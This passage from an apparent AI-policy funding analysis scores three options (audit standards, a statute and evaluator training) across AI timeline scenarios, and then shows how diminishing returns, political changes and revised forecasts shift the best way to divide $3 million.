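| Rise in chance of success from $1 million | 15 points | 3 points | 10 points |
| Chance of working in mid-2028, if won | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Chance of working at end of 2031, if won | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.6 |
| Chance of working at end of 2041, if won | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| Good done while working | 1 | 4 in 2031, 2 in 2041 | 1.5 |
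| **Score, short weights** | **8.1** | **4.2** | **5.6** |
| **Score, long weights** | **3.9** | **5.9** | **5.0** |

The statute does less extra good in 2041 because other laws might have supplied half of the benefit by then. As an example of the scoring, the audit standards' leverage in mid-2028 is 15 × 0.8 × 1 = 12. That date has a 50% chance under the short weights, so it contributes 6 of the standards' 8.1 points.

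The money should go to the standards if short timelines get more weight, and to the statute if long timelines do. Training ranks second in both cases, but its score is probably too low because trained evaluators would also improve the audits under the other two policies.

Leverage can change this ranking. If takeover risk is so much higher on short timelines that good done in mid-2028 counts three times as much, the standards score 6.3 even with the long weights, which put only a 10% chance on mid-2028. That places the standards above the statute.

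The best way for the funder to divide $3 million also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each further million spent on a policy achieves half as much as the one before, the best division is $1 million for each policy with either set of weights, so people who disagree about timelines could support the same budget. If each further million achieves 80% as much, training still gets $1 million with either set, but the other $2 million goes to the standards with short-timeline weights and to the statute with long-timeline weights.

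A change in politics can matter as much as a change in forecasts. Suppose the White House starts to oppose common audit standards, so that $1 million raises their chance of success by 5 points instead of 15. The standards' score with short weights falls from 8.1 to 2.7, below both alternatives, even though timeline forecasts haven't changed. A funder should therefore revise the estimates when a new Congress meets, when a president takes office, and after a major incident.

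When a forecast changes, the dates may need revising as well as the weights. Someone who adopts the AI Futures Project's November view should add a date in 2027. For that date, the statute would score zero and training almost nothing, while the standards could help if companies adopted them in time. But a campaign that reorganised after every new forecast would never get a law passed. Redirecting new money is usually less disruptive than moving staff who have spent two years getting to know a committee.
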